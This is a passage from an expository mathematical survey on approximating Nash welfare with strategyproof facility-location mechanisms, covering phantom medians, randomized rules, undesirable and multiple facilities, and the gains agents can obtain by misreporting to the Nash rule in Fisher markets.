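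Like the midpoint, MidOrNearest gives every agent a utility of at least 1/2, so the same upper bound of 2 holds.

To see the difference between the two forms, put $n - 1$ agents at 0 and one at 1/2, with $n \ge 3$. MidOrNearest puts the facility at 1/2, which gives the lone agent a utility of 1 and everyone else 1/2. The Nash location is 0, because the lone agent pulls with a force of only 2 against at least two agents who resist with a force of 1 each. The lone agent then has a utility of 1/2 and everyone else has 1. The ratio of the products is

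$$\frac{1/2}{(1/2)^{n-1}} = 2^{n-2},$$

and the ratio of the geometric means is $2^{1 - 2/n}$.

| Agents | Product ratio | Geometric-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 256 | 1.74 |
| 100 | $3 \times 10^{29}$ | 1.97 |

Lam and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio for the product is $2^{n-2}$. The ratio for the geometric mean approaches 2 from below as $n$ grows.

MidOrNearest also does very well by two other measures of fairness. Lam and colleagues show that its ratio for the minimum utility is 3/2, the lowest that any deterministic strategyproof mechanism can have. Walsh considers the Gini index, which is 0 when all utilities are equal and rises with inequality. Since the optimal index can be 0, which makes ratios useless, Walsh measures equality as 1 minus the index. MidOrNearest has a ratio of at most 6/5 for this measure, the lowest that any anonymous, Pareto efficient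 and strategyproof deterministic mechanism can guarantee.

For Nash welfare, however, MidOrNearest favors the middle of the line too strongly. A single agent at 1/2 can keep the facility half the line's length away from 99 others.

### What strategyproofness costs

Walsh also gave a lower bound for anonymous, Pareto efficient mechanisms, using two agents. With two agents there is only one phantom, at some point $a$. If the agents are at 0 and $a$, the facility goes to $a$, and the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 - a}$ instead of the $1 - a/2$ that the midpoint would give. If they are at $a$ and 1, the facility goes to $a$ again, and the geometric mean is $\sqrt a$ instead of $(1 + a)/2$. At $a = 1/2$ both ratios are

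$$\frac{3/4}{\sqrt{1/2}} = \frac{3}{2\sqrt2} \approx 1.061,$$

and any other $a$ makes one of them larger. MidOrNearest has its phantom at 1/2, so it is the best choice for two agents. Walsh left open where the best ratio lies between 1.061 and 2 when there may be more.

A short argument, found in neither paper, gives a better lower bound without requiring the mechanism to be anonymous or Pareto efficient. Suppose a deterministic strategyproof mechanism puts the facility at $p$ when $k$ agents are at 1 and the other $n - k$ are at 0. If the $k$ agents were instead at $p$, they could bring the facility to their own location by claiming to be at 1, so the mechanism must also put it at $p$ when they are honest. By the same reasoning, the facility must be at $p$ when the $n - k$ agents are at $p$ and the other $k$ are at 1.

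This assumes that agents at the same location can't gain by lying together, although strategyproofness rules out only lies by one agent. The stronger property follows by having the agents change their reports one at a time, since no single change can bring the facility closer to their shared location. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026) also relies on this property, which it states before deriving its own bound for randomized mechanisms.

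The mechanism therefore treats a nearby minority the same as a distant one. With $n - k$ agents at 0, it puts the facility at $p$ whether the other $k$ are at $p$ or at 1. The Nash location differs between these cases, and often stays at 0 when the minority is close.

First let half of the agents be in each group. The two cases with agents at $p$ then give the same ratios as Walsh's two agents, so the larger of the two is at least 1.061. In product form, the ratio is at least

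$$\left(\frac{3}{2\sqrt2}\right)^n = \left(\frac98\right)^{n/2},$$

which is about 360 for 100 agents. Lam and colleagues asked in 2023 whether a strategyproof mechanism could achieve a product ratio that grows only linearly with $n$. For deterministic mechanisms the answer is no, because this bound grows exponentially.

Unequal groups give a higher bound. Suppose two thirds of the agents start at 0, one third start at 1, and $p \le 1/2$.

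If the smaller group is at $p$ and the larger one at 0, the Nash location is 0, with a geometric mean of $(1-p)^{1/3}$. With the facility at $p$, it is $(1-p)^{2/3}$, so the ratio is

$$(1 - p)^{-1/3}.$$

If the larger group is at $p$ and the smaller one at 1, an agent at $p$ and an agent at 1 have a combined utility of $1 + p$ wherever the facility is between them. The Nash location gives two thirds of this to the agent at $p$ and one third to the agent at 1. With the facility at $p$, they get 1 and $p$ instead, so the ratio is

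$$\frac{\left(\tfrac23(1+p)\right)^{2/3}\left(\tfrac13(1+p)\right)^{1/3}}{p^{1/3}} = (1+p)\left(\frac{4}{27p}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Raising $p$ increases the ratio when the minority is nearby and decreases it when the minority is distant. The two ratios are equal at $p \approx 0.206$, where both are about 1.080. The nearby-minority ratio is even larger when $p$ exceeds 1/2. So for any number of agents divisible by three, no deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a geometric-mean ratio below about 1.080.

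### Phantoms that reach the limit

A suitable choice of phantoms achieves this ratio of 1.080. To see why, suppose a phantom median puts the facility at $y$ and the Nash location is at $z$, to its left. Moving the facility from $y$ to $z$ multiplies each agent's utility by some factor. For an agent to the left of $y$, the factor is largest if the agent is at 0, where it equals $(1-z)/(1-y)$. For an agent at $y$ or to its right, it is largest if the agent is at $y$, where it equals $1 - y + z$. If a share $s$ of the agents is to the left of $y$, the geometric-mean ratio is therefore at most

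$$\left(\frac{1-z}{1-y}\right)^{s}(1-y+z)^{1-s}.$$

This bound increases with $s$, because the first factor is above 1 and the second is below 1. The phantoms limit $s$, because at most $n - 1$ of the $2n - 1$ points can be to the left of their median. If $p_{k-1} < y \le p_k$, then $k - 1$ phantoms are to the left of $y$, so at most $n - k$ agents are. Putting those agents at 0 and the other $k$ at $y$ reaches the bound. When $z$ is chosen optimally, the bound never falls as $y$ rises, so the worst position is $y = p_k$.

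When the Nash location is to the left of the facility, the worst case for phantom $p_k$ therefore has $n - k$ agents at 0 and $k$ at $p_k$. When it is to the right, the worst case has $n - k$ agents at $p_k$ and $k$ at 1. These are the same cases that gave the lower bound. The planner's best choice is to place each phantom where the ratios in its two worst cases are equal. These positions rise with $k$, so they form a valid phantom median.

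If $r = k/n$ is the share of agents at 1 and is no more than 0.4, the best position $p$ for the phantom solves

$$(1-p)^{2r-1} = \frac{(1+p)\,r^r(1-r)^{1-r}}{p^r}.$$

The table shows where different mechanisms put the facility when a share $r$ of the agents is at 1 and the rest are at 0. The last column gives the smallest ratio that a deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee across the three cases connected with that share. Positions for shares above one half mirror those for shares below it.

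| Share at 1 | Median | Best phantoms for Nash welfare | Uniform Phantom | MidOrNearest | Lowest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.034 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.062 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.080 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.074 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.061 |

The last column peaks at about 1.080, when the share is close to one third. So no gap remains for deterministic mechanisms with an arbitrary number of agents, and the best geometric-mean ratio is 1.080 rather than 2. For the product, the best ratio grows roughly like $1.080^n$.

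When everyone is at one end or the other, the Nash location is the average of their positions. In such polarized cases, the best phantoms put the facility closer to the majority than the Nash location, because the minority may only be claiming to be at the far end.

### The price of fair shares

The Uniform Phantom mechanism puts the facility at the average in every polarized case. Aziz and colleagues proved that it is the only strategyproof mechanism that satisfies Unanimous Fair Share. This guarantee requires the average in polarized cases, which determines the position of every phantom. The resulting evenly spaced phantoms also satisfy the guarantee in all other cases. If $k$ agents share a point and the facility is elsewhere, the distance between them and the facility spans at most $n - k$ gaps between neighbouring phantoms. Each gap has length $1/n$, so the distance is at most $1 - k/n$,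 as the guarantee requires.

For the sum of utilities, Aziz and colleagues show that this mechanism has the same limit of 1.207 as the Nash location and the average. They do not give its ratio for Nash welfare, but the bound above supplies it. With evenly spaced phantoms, a facility at $y$ has at most a share $1 - y$ of the agents to its left, so the logarithm of the geometric-mean ratio is at most

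$$(1-y)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-y} + y\ln(1-y+z).$$

For the values of $y$ that matter, the maximum over $z$ is at $z = 0$, where the expression becomes $-(1-2y)\ln(1-y)$. This is largest at $y \approx 0.27$, which gives a ratio of about 1.156.

An example with 100 agents, 73 at 0 and 27 at 0.27, comes very close to this ratio. There are 26 phantoms strictly between the two groups, so the hundredth point from the left is at 0.27 and the facility goes there. The Nash location is 0, because moving the facility right from 0 would raise the minority's total log utility at a rate of 27/0.73, or about 37, and lower the majority's at a rate of 73. At 0.27, the majority's utility is 0.73 and the minority's is 1, while at 0 the majority's is 1 and the minority's is 0.73. The ratio is therefore $0.73^{0.27 - 0.73} \approx 1.156$ for the geometric mean of utilities and nearly 2 million for their product.

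Guaranteeing fair shares to groups therefore raises the best possible geometric-mean ratio from 1.080 to 1.156. Guaranteeing them only to individuals has a much smaller effect. Aziz and colleagues show that a phantom median gives every agent a utility of at least $1/n$ exactly when all its phantoms are between $1/n$ and $1 - 1/n$. A few of the best phantoms for Nash welfare fall outside this range. With 99 agents at 0 and one at 1, they put the facility at about 0.004, so the lone agent's utility is less than 1/100. Moving these few phantoms to the nearest end of the range fixes this, and it doesn't raise the overall ratio of 1.080 if there are at least 12 agents.

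The Constrained Median also satisfies the individual guarantee, and Aziz and colleagues show that it has the lowest possible ratio for the sum among all rules that do. This ratio is

$$1 + \frac{n-2}{n^2 - 2n + 2},$$

which is about 1.01 for 100 agents. For Nash welfare, however, the mechanism can do badly. If 50 agents are at 0.01 and 50 are at 1, it puts the facility at 0.01. The geometric mean is then 0.1, compared with 0.505 at the midpoint. In general, its geometric-mean ratio grows roughly like $\sqrt n/2$.

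The following table compares the mechanisms across all groups. For the sum, the worst cases of the best Nash phantoms have every agent at one of the two ends of the line. For the minimum, the worst case of any phantom median with symmetric phantoms has one agent at 1 and all the others at the first phantom.

| Mechanism | Sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | Unbounded | Unbounded |
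| Constrained Median | Approaches 1 | About $\sqrt n/2$ | $(n+1)/2$ |
| Best phantoms for Nash welfare | 1.117 | 1.080 | About $1.36n$ |
| Uniform Phantom | 1.207 | 1.156 | $(n+1)/2$ |
| MidOrNearest | $2 - 2/n$ | 2 | 3/2 |

The Uniform Phantom mechanism is a strong choice for planners who care about the geometric mean. It is easy to explain, it gives groups a clear guarantee, and its worst-case ratio is only about 7% above the lowest possible. The best Nash phantoms also have a lower sum ratio, but they give small minorities less protection.

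### Drawing the location by lot

Randomized mechanisms can discourage lying by creating a chance that a false report will move the facility away from the agent who made it. The best known example is the LRM mechanism of Procaccia and Tennenholtz, which puts the facility at the leftmost reported location with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint between them with probability 1/2.

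Suppose the leftmost agent claims to be $\delta$ further left than it is. The midpoint moves $\delta/2$ closer to it, which reduces its expected distance from the facility by at most $\delta/4$. But with probability 1/4 the facility goes to the location it reported, a distance $\delta$ away, which increases its expected distance by $\delta/4$. The agent therefore has no expected gain from lying.

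LRM is worse than MidOrNearest for Nash welfare when there are three or more agents. With $n - 1$ agents at 0 and one at 1, it gives someone zero utility half of the time and everyone a utility of 1/2 the rest of the time, so the expected geometric mean is 1/4. This is its worst case, and the ratio is

$$\frac{4\,(n-1)^{(n-1)/n}}{n},$$

which is 2 for two agents, 2.12 for three, 2.89 for ten and 3.78 for a hundred. Walsh gives the ratio as 2.52 for three agents and 4 for any larger number, but 4 is only the limit as $n$ grows.

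These figures measure Nash welfare after the draw. A planner could instead multiply the agents' expected utilities before the draw. Under LRM, no agent's expected distance exceeds half the line's length, so the geometric mean of expected utilities is at least 1/2 and the ratio is at most 2.

A better randomized mechanism may exist, but it can't always achieve the optimal geometric mean. Walsh gives no lower bound for the expected geometric mean, but a short calculation provides one for any even number of agents. Suppose half of them are at 0 and half at 1/2, and let $d$ be the facility's expected distance from 1/2. The Nash location is 1/4, so the facility's expected distance from it is at least $1/4 - d$. If the second half are at 1 instead, the Nash location becomes 1/2, but the facility's expected distance from 1/2 must still be at least $d$, because otherwise agents at 1/2 could gain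 by claiming to be at 1.

If the facility is at a distance $t$ from the Nash location, the geometric mean is at most $\sqrt{9/16 - t^2}$ before the move and equals $\sqrt{1/4 - t^2}$ after it. Both expressions are concave in $t$, so randomizing the distance can't raise their expected values above those at its average. The two ratios are therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \frac{16}{9}\left(\frac14 - d\right)^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 4d^2}}.$$

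The first falls and the second rises as $d$ increases to 1/4. Both equal $\sqrt{25/24} \approx 1.021$ at $d = 1/10$. Since a deterministic mechanism is a special case of a randomized one, the best ratio for randomized mechanisms is between 1.021 and 1.080, but its exact value is an open question.

### A linear ratio for the expected product

The answer to the question about linear product ratios reverses if the mechanism can randomize. One randomized mechanism, which neither Lam and colleagues nor Walsh discuss, chooses with equal probability among $n + 1$ locations: the $n$ reported locations and the Nash location computed from them.

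This mechanism is strategyproof. If an agent misreports its location by $\delta$, the Nash location moves by at most $\delta$. The lie can therefore bring the facility at most $\delta$ closer in the one outcome, out of $n + 1$ equally likely ones, that uses the Nash location. In another outcome, the facility goes to the agent's reported location, which is now $\delta$ away from its true location. The other outcomes don't change, so the agent can't gain on average.

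With probability $1/(n+1)$ the product of utilities reaches its maximum, so the expected product is at least $1/(n+1)$ of that maximum. The product ratio is therefore at most $n + 1$. For 100 agents this bound is 101, while no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below about 360.

Yet few planners would want to use this mechanism. If 50 agents are at 0 and 50 are at 1, it puts the facility at one end in 100 of the 101 equally likely outcomes, which leaves half the agents with nothing. Its geometric-mean ratio here is also 101. MidOrNearest always puts the facility at 1/2, which is optimal. One rare success can make the expected product look good, so the expected geometric mean is a better guide for comparing randomized mechanisms.

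### What happens if agents do lie

A planner could also use a manipulable rule and accept that agents will exaggerate. Aziz and colleagues studied the resulting Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its report while the others keep theirs. They showed that if the planner places the facility at the average of the reports, its equilibrium location is the same as under the Uniform Phantom mechanism with honest reports.

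For the 73 agents at 0 and 27 at 0.27, the average of their true locations is about 0.07. If the 27 agents all claim to be at 1, the average moves to 0.27, where they want the facility. The others can't pull it back because they are already reporting 0. In equilibrium, the average therefore has the same worst-case geometric-mean ratio as the Uniform Phantom mechanism, 1.156.

The theorem applies to any rule that satisfies Unanimous Fair Share, changes continuously with the reports, and always moves the facility right when some reports move right and none move left. The Nash location fails the last condition. For agents at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the Nash location is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 when the last agent moves to 1.

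This failure allows other equilibria. Suppose ten agents all report 0.3, wherever they really are. If one agent reports 1 instead, it pulls the facility with a force of about 3.3, and if it reports 0, with a force of about 1.4. The other nine resist with a combined force of 9, so no agent can move the facility alone. The facility can therefore stay at 0.3 even if every agent would prefer it at 1.

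## Undesirable facilities and more than one facility

A landfill or a prison has to go somewhere, but the people who live nearby would rather have it elsewhere. The standard model for such facilities keeps the line from 0 to 1 and makes each agent's utility its distance from the facility:

$$u_i(y) = |x_i - y|.$$

When the facility is desirable, the planner can always give every agent a utility of at least 1/2. But an agent at the same location as an undesirable facility has zero utility, so placing the facility at any agent's location makes the product of utilities zero.

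### One peak in every gap

Each agent now pushes the facility away with a force $1/u_i$, which grows without limit as the facility approaches that agent. Between two neighbouring agents, the product rises from zero to a single peak and falls back to zero. To the left or right of all the agents, the best location is the end of the line on that side. A planner can therefore find the Nash optimum by comparing at most $n + 1$ locations. The sum of distances is even easier to maximize, because its maximum is always at 0 or 1.

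*Proportional Fairness in Obnoxious Facility Location* (Lam, Aziz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two agents at 0.1 and four at 0.8. The table compares the end of the line at 0, the peak between the groups, and the location with the highest minimum utility.

| Facility at | Utility at 0.1 | Utility at 0.8 | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.400 |
| 1/3 | 0.233 | 0.467 | 2.33 | 0.370 |
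| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.1 | 0.350 |

The Nash and utilitarian optima are both 0, which leaves the pair only 0.1 away from the facility. This is less than the paper's proposed fair share for undesirable facilities, which requires $k$ agents at the same point to be at least $k/(2n)$ away, or 1/6 for the pair. Some location always meets this standard, because each group rules out a stretch of length $k/n$ around itself and these stretches can't cover the whole line.

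The proof that the Nash location always satisfies Unanimous Fair Share for a desirable facility relies on concave utilities. When the facility is undesirable, utility is distance, which is not concave. If the facility moves from 0 toward 1/3, it has to pass the pair before they gain anything.

### At most two possible locations

In December 2025 Chan and colleagues worked out how well strategyproof mechanisms can do in this model. They start from a theorem by Ibara and Nagamochi that a deterministic strategyproof mechanism can choose between at most two points. With one agent, this is because an honest report must produce the point furthest from the agent that any report could produce, which is always either the leftmost or the rightmost.

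The theorem implies that the approximation ratio for Nash welfare is unbounded, whether one uses the product or the geometric mean. If the two points are $a$ and $b$ and one agent is at each, then whichever point the mechanism chooses, one agent has zero utility. The product is therefore zero, although other locations give both agents positive utility. For a desirable facility, by contrast, MidOrNearest achieved a geometric-mean ratio of 2.

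For the sum of utilities, the best deterministic ratio is 3. Majority Vote achieves it by putting the facility at the endpoint of whichever half of the line has fewer agents, or at 0 if there is a tie. With one agent at 0 and another just to the right of 1/2, the tie puts the facility at 0, where the total utility is about 1/2, compared with about 3/2 at 1.

Moving the two points does not help. If one agent is at $a$ and another is just to the right of the midpoint between $a$ and $b$, the first prefers $b$ and the second prefers $a$. If the mechanism chooses $a$, the total is about $(b-a)/2$, a third of the total at $b$. A mechanism that chooses $b$ in such a disagreement has the same problem when the agents' positions are mirrored.

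Chan and colleagues also show that the best deterministic ratio for power means of positive order $p$ is $(2^p + 1)^{1/p}$. This ratio rises from 3 at $p = 1$ to 5.8 at $p = 1/2$ and about 1,460 at $p = 1/10$. It grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0, where the power mean becomes the geometric mean.

### Ignoring the reports

Choosing at random from a fixed list of points does not solve the problem, because there may be an agent at every point. Chan and colleagues therefore consider drawing the location uniformly from the whole line. This draw ignores all reports, so no agent can gain by lying.

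To bound the loss, take an agent at $x \ge 1/2$. The best location for this agent is 0, which gives it a utility of $x$. Its expected utility from the random draw is

$$\int_0^1 |x - y|\,dy = \frac{x^2 + (1-x)^2}{2}.$$

The ratio of $x$ to this expected utility is largest at $x = 1/\sqrt2$, where it equals $\sqrt2 + 1 \approx 2.414$. By symmetry, the same bound holds for agents in the left half. Every agent's expected utility is therefore at least $1/2.414$ of the most the agent could get, and the geometric mean of these expected utilities is at least the same fraction of the optimum.

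Chan and colleagues state this bound for a different quantity, the expected geometric mean after the draw, but it is slightly too low for that quantity. For example, with agents at 0.6 and 0.8, the best location is 0, which gives a geometric mean of 0.693. The random draw gives an expected geometric mean of about 0.279, so the ratio is 2.49.

The ratio for the expected geometric mean is still bounded. Averaging the logarithm of an agent's utility over the draw gives $x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x) - 1$, which is below the logarithm of its best utility by

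$$1 + (1-x)\ln\frac{x}{1-x} \le 1.279.$$

The expected geometric mean is at least as large as the exponential of the average log utility, so the ratio is at most $e^{1.279} \approx 3.59$.

A random location does this well for two reasons. An agent's maximum possible utility is between 1/2 and 1 wherever it lives, so the planner would learn little from its report about what it stands to lose. The facility also rarely lands close to any particular agent, since the probability that it lands within a distance $t$ is at most $2t$. The minimum utility, however, depends entirely on the agent nearest the facility, and the ratio of the uniform draw grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

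Tossing a coin between 0 and 1 gives every agent an expected utility of 1/2. If the planner multiplies expected utilities, the coin toss has a ratio of at most 2, which is better than the uniform draw. But if there are agents at both 0 and 1, one of them always gets zero utility, so the expected geometric mean after the toss is zero.

No randomized strategyproof mechanism can always achieve the optimum. Chan and colleagues consider agents at 1/3 and 2/3, whose distances from the facility add up to at most 1. At least one of them, say the agent at 2/3, therefore has an expected distance of at most 1/2. Suppose this agent is at 1 instead. The facility's expected distance from 2/3 must still be at most 1/2, since otherwise an agent at 2/3 would gain by claiming to be at 1.

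With agents at 1/3 and 1, the best location is 0, where the product is 1/3. But 0 is at a distance of 2/3 from the point 2/3, so the mechanism can't always choose it. The best it can do is to choose 0 with probability 3/4 and 2/3 with probability 1/4, for an expected product of

$$\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac19 = \tfrac5{18}.$$

This is smaller than 1/3 by a factor of 6/5. The expected geometric mean is at most the square root of the expected product, so its ratio is at least $\sqrt{6/5} \approx 1.095$. Averaging the two geometric means directly gives a slightly stronger bound of $12/(9 + \sqrt3) \approx 1.118$ from the same example.

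### When every option is a cost

Some decisions distribute only burdens, such as power cuts during a shortage. Neither minimizing nor maximizing the product of people's burdens distributes them fairly. If two people share a chore and bear burdens $s$ and $1 - s$, the product is smallest when one of them does the whole chore. Maximizing the product would split this chore equally, but with several chores it would give them to the people who dislike them most.

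The product of utilities rises when the total rises or when a fixed total is divided more equally. When the facility imposes costs instead, a planner wants a lower total, which tends to lower the product of costs, but also a more equal division, which raises that product for a fixed total.

In July 2026 Cookson and colleagues studied lotteries over public options that impose costs. They begin by reversing the inequality that defines proportional fairness. If $c_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s expected cost under the lottery $x$, then every other lottery $y$ must satisfy

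$$\frac1n\sum_i \frac{c_i(y)}{c_i(x)} \ge 1.$$

This condition is weak on its own. Giving the whole chore to one person satisfies it, because any change would raise the other person's cost from zero, which counts as an infinite percentage increase. A second condition therefore requires everyone to bear some cost. When dividing chores, the allocations that meet both conditions are the equilibria of a market in which everyone must earn the same amount by doing chores.

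For public decisions, however, the two conditions can penalize large groups. Suppose a landfill must go next to either a village of $k$ households or a single farm, and it imposes a cost of 1 on everyone next to it and 0 on everyone else. If the village gets it with probability $q$, each household's expected cost is $q$ and the farm's is $1 - q$. The only lottery that meets both conditions has $q = k/(k+1)$, which maximizes $q^k(1-q)$. A village of nine households would get the landfill 90% of the time, and a larger village would get it more often.

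Cookson and colleagues propose a rule called Flipped-MNW, which converts costs to utilities before multiplying them. An agent's utility is its highest possible cost minus its actual cost. In the example, the rule maximizes $(1-q)^k q$, so the village of nine gets the landfill only 10% of the time. In general, each agent's utility is at least $1/n$ of the difference in cost between its worst and best options. The rule is less suitable for dividing chores because it can leave someone with more than $1/n$ of their cost for doing all the chores, even though an allocation that avoids this always exists.

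The same conversion works for undesirable facilities. If an agent's cost is 1 minus its distance from the facility, its highest possible cost is 1, so its converted utility is the distance. But Flipped-MNW also allows lotteries, which provide the protection that the Nash optimum lacked. For the two agents at 0.1 and four at 0.8, the rule puts the facility at 1 with probability 0.36 and at 0 otherwise. Each agent at 0.1 then has an expected distance of 0.39 from the facility, compared with 0.1 when the facility is always at 0.

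### Two desirable facilities

When a planner can build two desirable facilities, each agent uses the nearer one and has a utility of 1 minus the distance to it. If the planner knows every agent's location, the Nash optimum is still easy to compute. One facility serves the leftmost agents and the other serves the rest, so the planner can try all $n - 1$ ways to divide them and find the Nash location for each group.

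If agents may lie, the planner can use the EndPoint mechanism, which puts one facility at the leftmost reported location and the other at the rightmost. An agent between them who lies can move a facility only further away. Walsh shows that the mechanism has an approximation ratio of 2 for the geometric mean. Nobody is more than half the line's length from the nearer facility, so every utility is at least 1/2.

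Suppose one agent is at 0, one is at 1, and the other $n - 2$ are at 1/2. EndPoint serves the two outer agents perfectly and gives everyone else a utility of 1/2. With facilities at 1/2 and 1, only the agent at 0 would have to travel. The products are $2^{-(n-2)}$ and $1/2$, so the ratio of the geometric means is

$$2^{1 - 3/n},$$

which is 1.62 for ten agents and 1.96 for a hundred.

Walsh also describes a version of EndPoint that keeps the facilities away from the ends of the line. With three or more agents, it puts the left facility as close to 1/4 as possible and the right one as close to 3/4 as possible, while keeping both between the outermost agents. Walsh proves that this mechanism is strategyproof and analyses it using the Gini index, but gives no ratio for Nash welfare. However, no agent is more than 1/4 from a facility, so every utility is at least 3/4 and the geometric-mean ratio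 is at most 4/3. With one agent at 1/4 and all the others at 0, the mechanism puts both facilities at 1/4, and the ratio approaches 4/3 as the number of agents grows.

The same example shows why researchers who study distances favour the original EndPoint. Two facilities could reduce everyone's distance to zero in this example, so a mechanism that leaves any distance has an infinite ratio. According to Walsh, EndPoint is the only deterministic strategyproof mechanism on the unbounded line with a bounded ratio for the maximum distance.

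Walsh's lower bound of 169/168 for two facilities comes from an example with three agents at 0, 1/2 and 3/4, where the last may claim to be at 1. The right facility is best placed at 5/8 if the third agent is at 3/4, and at 3/4 if that agent is at 1 and the left facility serves only the agent at 0. Always choosing these locations would reward the lie, so the mechanism must choose a worse location in at least one case. If the mechanism instead pairs the agents at 0 and 1/2 in the second case, the mirror image of the example applies. The loss is smallest when the right facility is 3/52 away from 3/4 in both cases.

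Walsh lists 169/168 alongside ratios for the geometric mean, but the calculation gives it for the product of the three utilities. The bound for the geometric mean is the cube root of 169/168, about 1.002. The best deterministic ratio for two facilities is therefore between 1.002 and 4/3. This range is much wider than for one facility, where the best ratio is 1.080.

### Capacity limits and the plane

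*Facility Location Problem with Capacity Constraints* (2019) proves that when each facility can serve only a limited number of agents, minimizing the total or the maximum distance is NP-hard, even if all agents' locations are known. The proof is a reduction from the problem of dividing $3m$ numbers into $m$ groups of three with equal sums. It places $B$ agents at each of $m$ points, where $B$ is the required sum, and has one facility for each number, with that number as its capacity. All agents can be served at their own location only if the numbers can be divided as required.

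The proof also works for Nash welfare, because the product of utilities equals 1 exactly when every distance is zero. The proof requires many facilities with different capacities. If the number of facilities is fixed or their capacities are identical, the total and maximum distances can be minimized in polynomial time.

A single desirable facility keeps some of its good properties in the plane. If the region is a square or a disc, and utility is 1 minus the distance divided by the region's greatest width, then utility is still concave in the facility's location. The Nash optimum is therefore easy to approximate, and $k$ agents at the same point still get at least $k/n$ each.

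Much less is known about truthful mechanisms in the plane. Always building at the centre gives everyone a utility of at least 1/2, so a geometric-mean ratio of 2 is possible without asking agents for their locations. Walsh points out that lower bounds for the line carry over to the plane, so no deterministic strategyproof mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 1.080. The best ratio between 1.080 and 2 appears to be an open question. The phantom medians that achieve 1.080 on the line depend on the order of the agents' locations, which points in the plane don't have.

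## How much an agent gains by lying to the Nash rule

An agent who lies to the Nash rule can at most double its utility when goods are divisible, but there is no such limit in general when they are indivisible. If agents can only say yes or no to each good, however, the Nash rule can break ties so that no agent gains by lying.

### How George makes vanilla cheap

When Alice and George report honestly, chocolate costs 1.2, vanilla costs 0.8 and George's utility is 5. George buys some of both, so their prices must make them equally good value according to his report. He can therefore change the prices by changing his report.

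Suppose he reports almost 9 for the chocolate and slightly more than 1 for the vanilla, instead of 6 and 4. Chocolate then costs almost 1.8 and vanilla only slightly more than 0.2. Alice still spends her whole budget on chocolate, so George gets all the vanilla as before, but he now has about 0.8 left for chocolate instead of 0.2. This buys him nearly 4/9 of it, and his true utility is nearly

$$4 + 6 \cdot \tfrac49 \approx 6.67,$$

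a third more than before. Alice gets 5/9 of the chocolate instead of 5/6, and her utility falls from 7.5 to 5.

George does best by pretending to care little about the vanilla, for which he has no serious competitor. But if he reports more than 9 for the chocolate, Alice buys both and gets all the vanilla. George is left with 5/9 of the chocolate, worth 3.33 to him, less than he gets by being honest. He therefore needs to know Alice's values quite accurately. Alice has no profitable lie, because she buys only chocolate and George's report sets its price.

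In a Fisher market, each buyer has a fixed budget. *Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010) gave an early example of a buyer with additive valuations who gains by misreporting them.

### Why a lie can't more than double utility

The incentive ratio of a rule $f$ is the largest factor by which one agent can multiply its utility by lying:

$$\sup \frac{u_i\bigl(f(u_i', u_{-i})\bigr)}{u_i\bigl(f(u_i, u_{-i})\bigr)},$$

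over all true utility functions $u_i$, all lies $u_i'$ and all reports $u_{-i}$ of the others. A strategyproof rule has a ratio of 1. For the Nash rule with divisible goods and additive valuations, the ratio is 2.

*Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses prices to prove that lying can at most double an agent's utility. The proof scales the liar's true values so that honest reporting would give the liar a utility of 1. At the prices under honest reporting, no bundle is then worth more to the liar than it costs, so it is enough to show that the bundle the liar gets by lying would cost at most 2 at those prices.

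Some goods in this bundle cost the same as before or more. At the honest prices, they would have cost no more than the liar now pays for them, which is at most 1. The honest agents spend at least as much as before on the other goods, which have become cheaper, and their share of these goods would have cost more than they now pay at the honest prices. The liar's share of the cheaper goods is therefore worth no more at the honest prices than it was before, which is also at most 1. In George's case, the vanilla would have cost 0.8 and the 4/9 of the chocolate about 0.53, or 1.33 in total.

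An example from the same paper comes close to doubling the liar's utility. There are $n$ agents and $n$ goods. One agent values every good at 1, and the others value every good except the first at 1. If everyone is honest, each good costs 1 and each agent has a utility of 1. Now suppose the first agent claims to have almost no interest in the first good. It still gets this good, because nobody else wants it, but pays almost nothing. It then spends its budget on an equal share of the other $n - 1$ goods, for a total utility of nearly

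$$1 + \frac{n-1}{n} = 2 - \frac1n.$$

The limit depends on the type of utility function. According to *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2018), the ratio in Fisher markets is also 2 when agents need goods in fixed proportions, and $e^{1/e} \approx 1.44$ when each agent spends a fixed share of its budget on each good. Polak also shows that the ratio is unbounded if agents bring goods to trade instead of a fixed amount of money, because a lie about preferences can then change how much each agent can afford.

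### Collusion

Huang and colleagues also ask how much a group of $c$ agents can gain by coordinating their lies. If each member's utility from honest reporting is scaled to 1, then by the same price argument the group's total gain is at most $c$, provided no member ends up worse off. The members therefore can't all more than double their utility, but one member can multiply its own by almost $c + 1$ if the others gain nothing.

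For example, suppose three of 100 agents value all 100 goods equally, and the other 97 agents want only the last 97 goods. Honest reports give everyone a utility of 1. If the three colluders deny wanting the first three goods, each gets 0.97 from an equal share of the rest. If the rule then gives each of them one of the unclaimed goods, each gets 1.97 in total. If it gives two of them only 0.03 of an unclaimed good each, which brings them back to 1, the third can get 3.91.

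The table compares the Nash rule with two others that have an incentive ratio of 2 for single agents. Under Probabilistic Serial, all agents consume their favourite remaining divisible good at the same speed until everything is gone. Under Round-Robin, they take turns picking indivisible goods.

| Rule | Largest factor that all $c$ members can gain | Largest factor for one member if no other member loses |
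|---|---|---|
| Nash rule | 2 | $c + 1$ |
| Probabilistic Serial | $c + 1$ | $c + 1$ |
| Round-Robin | $c + 1$ | Unbounded for $c \ge 2$ |

The Nash rule is therefore the hardest of the three for a group to exploit if every member wants a large gain.

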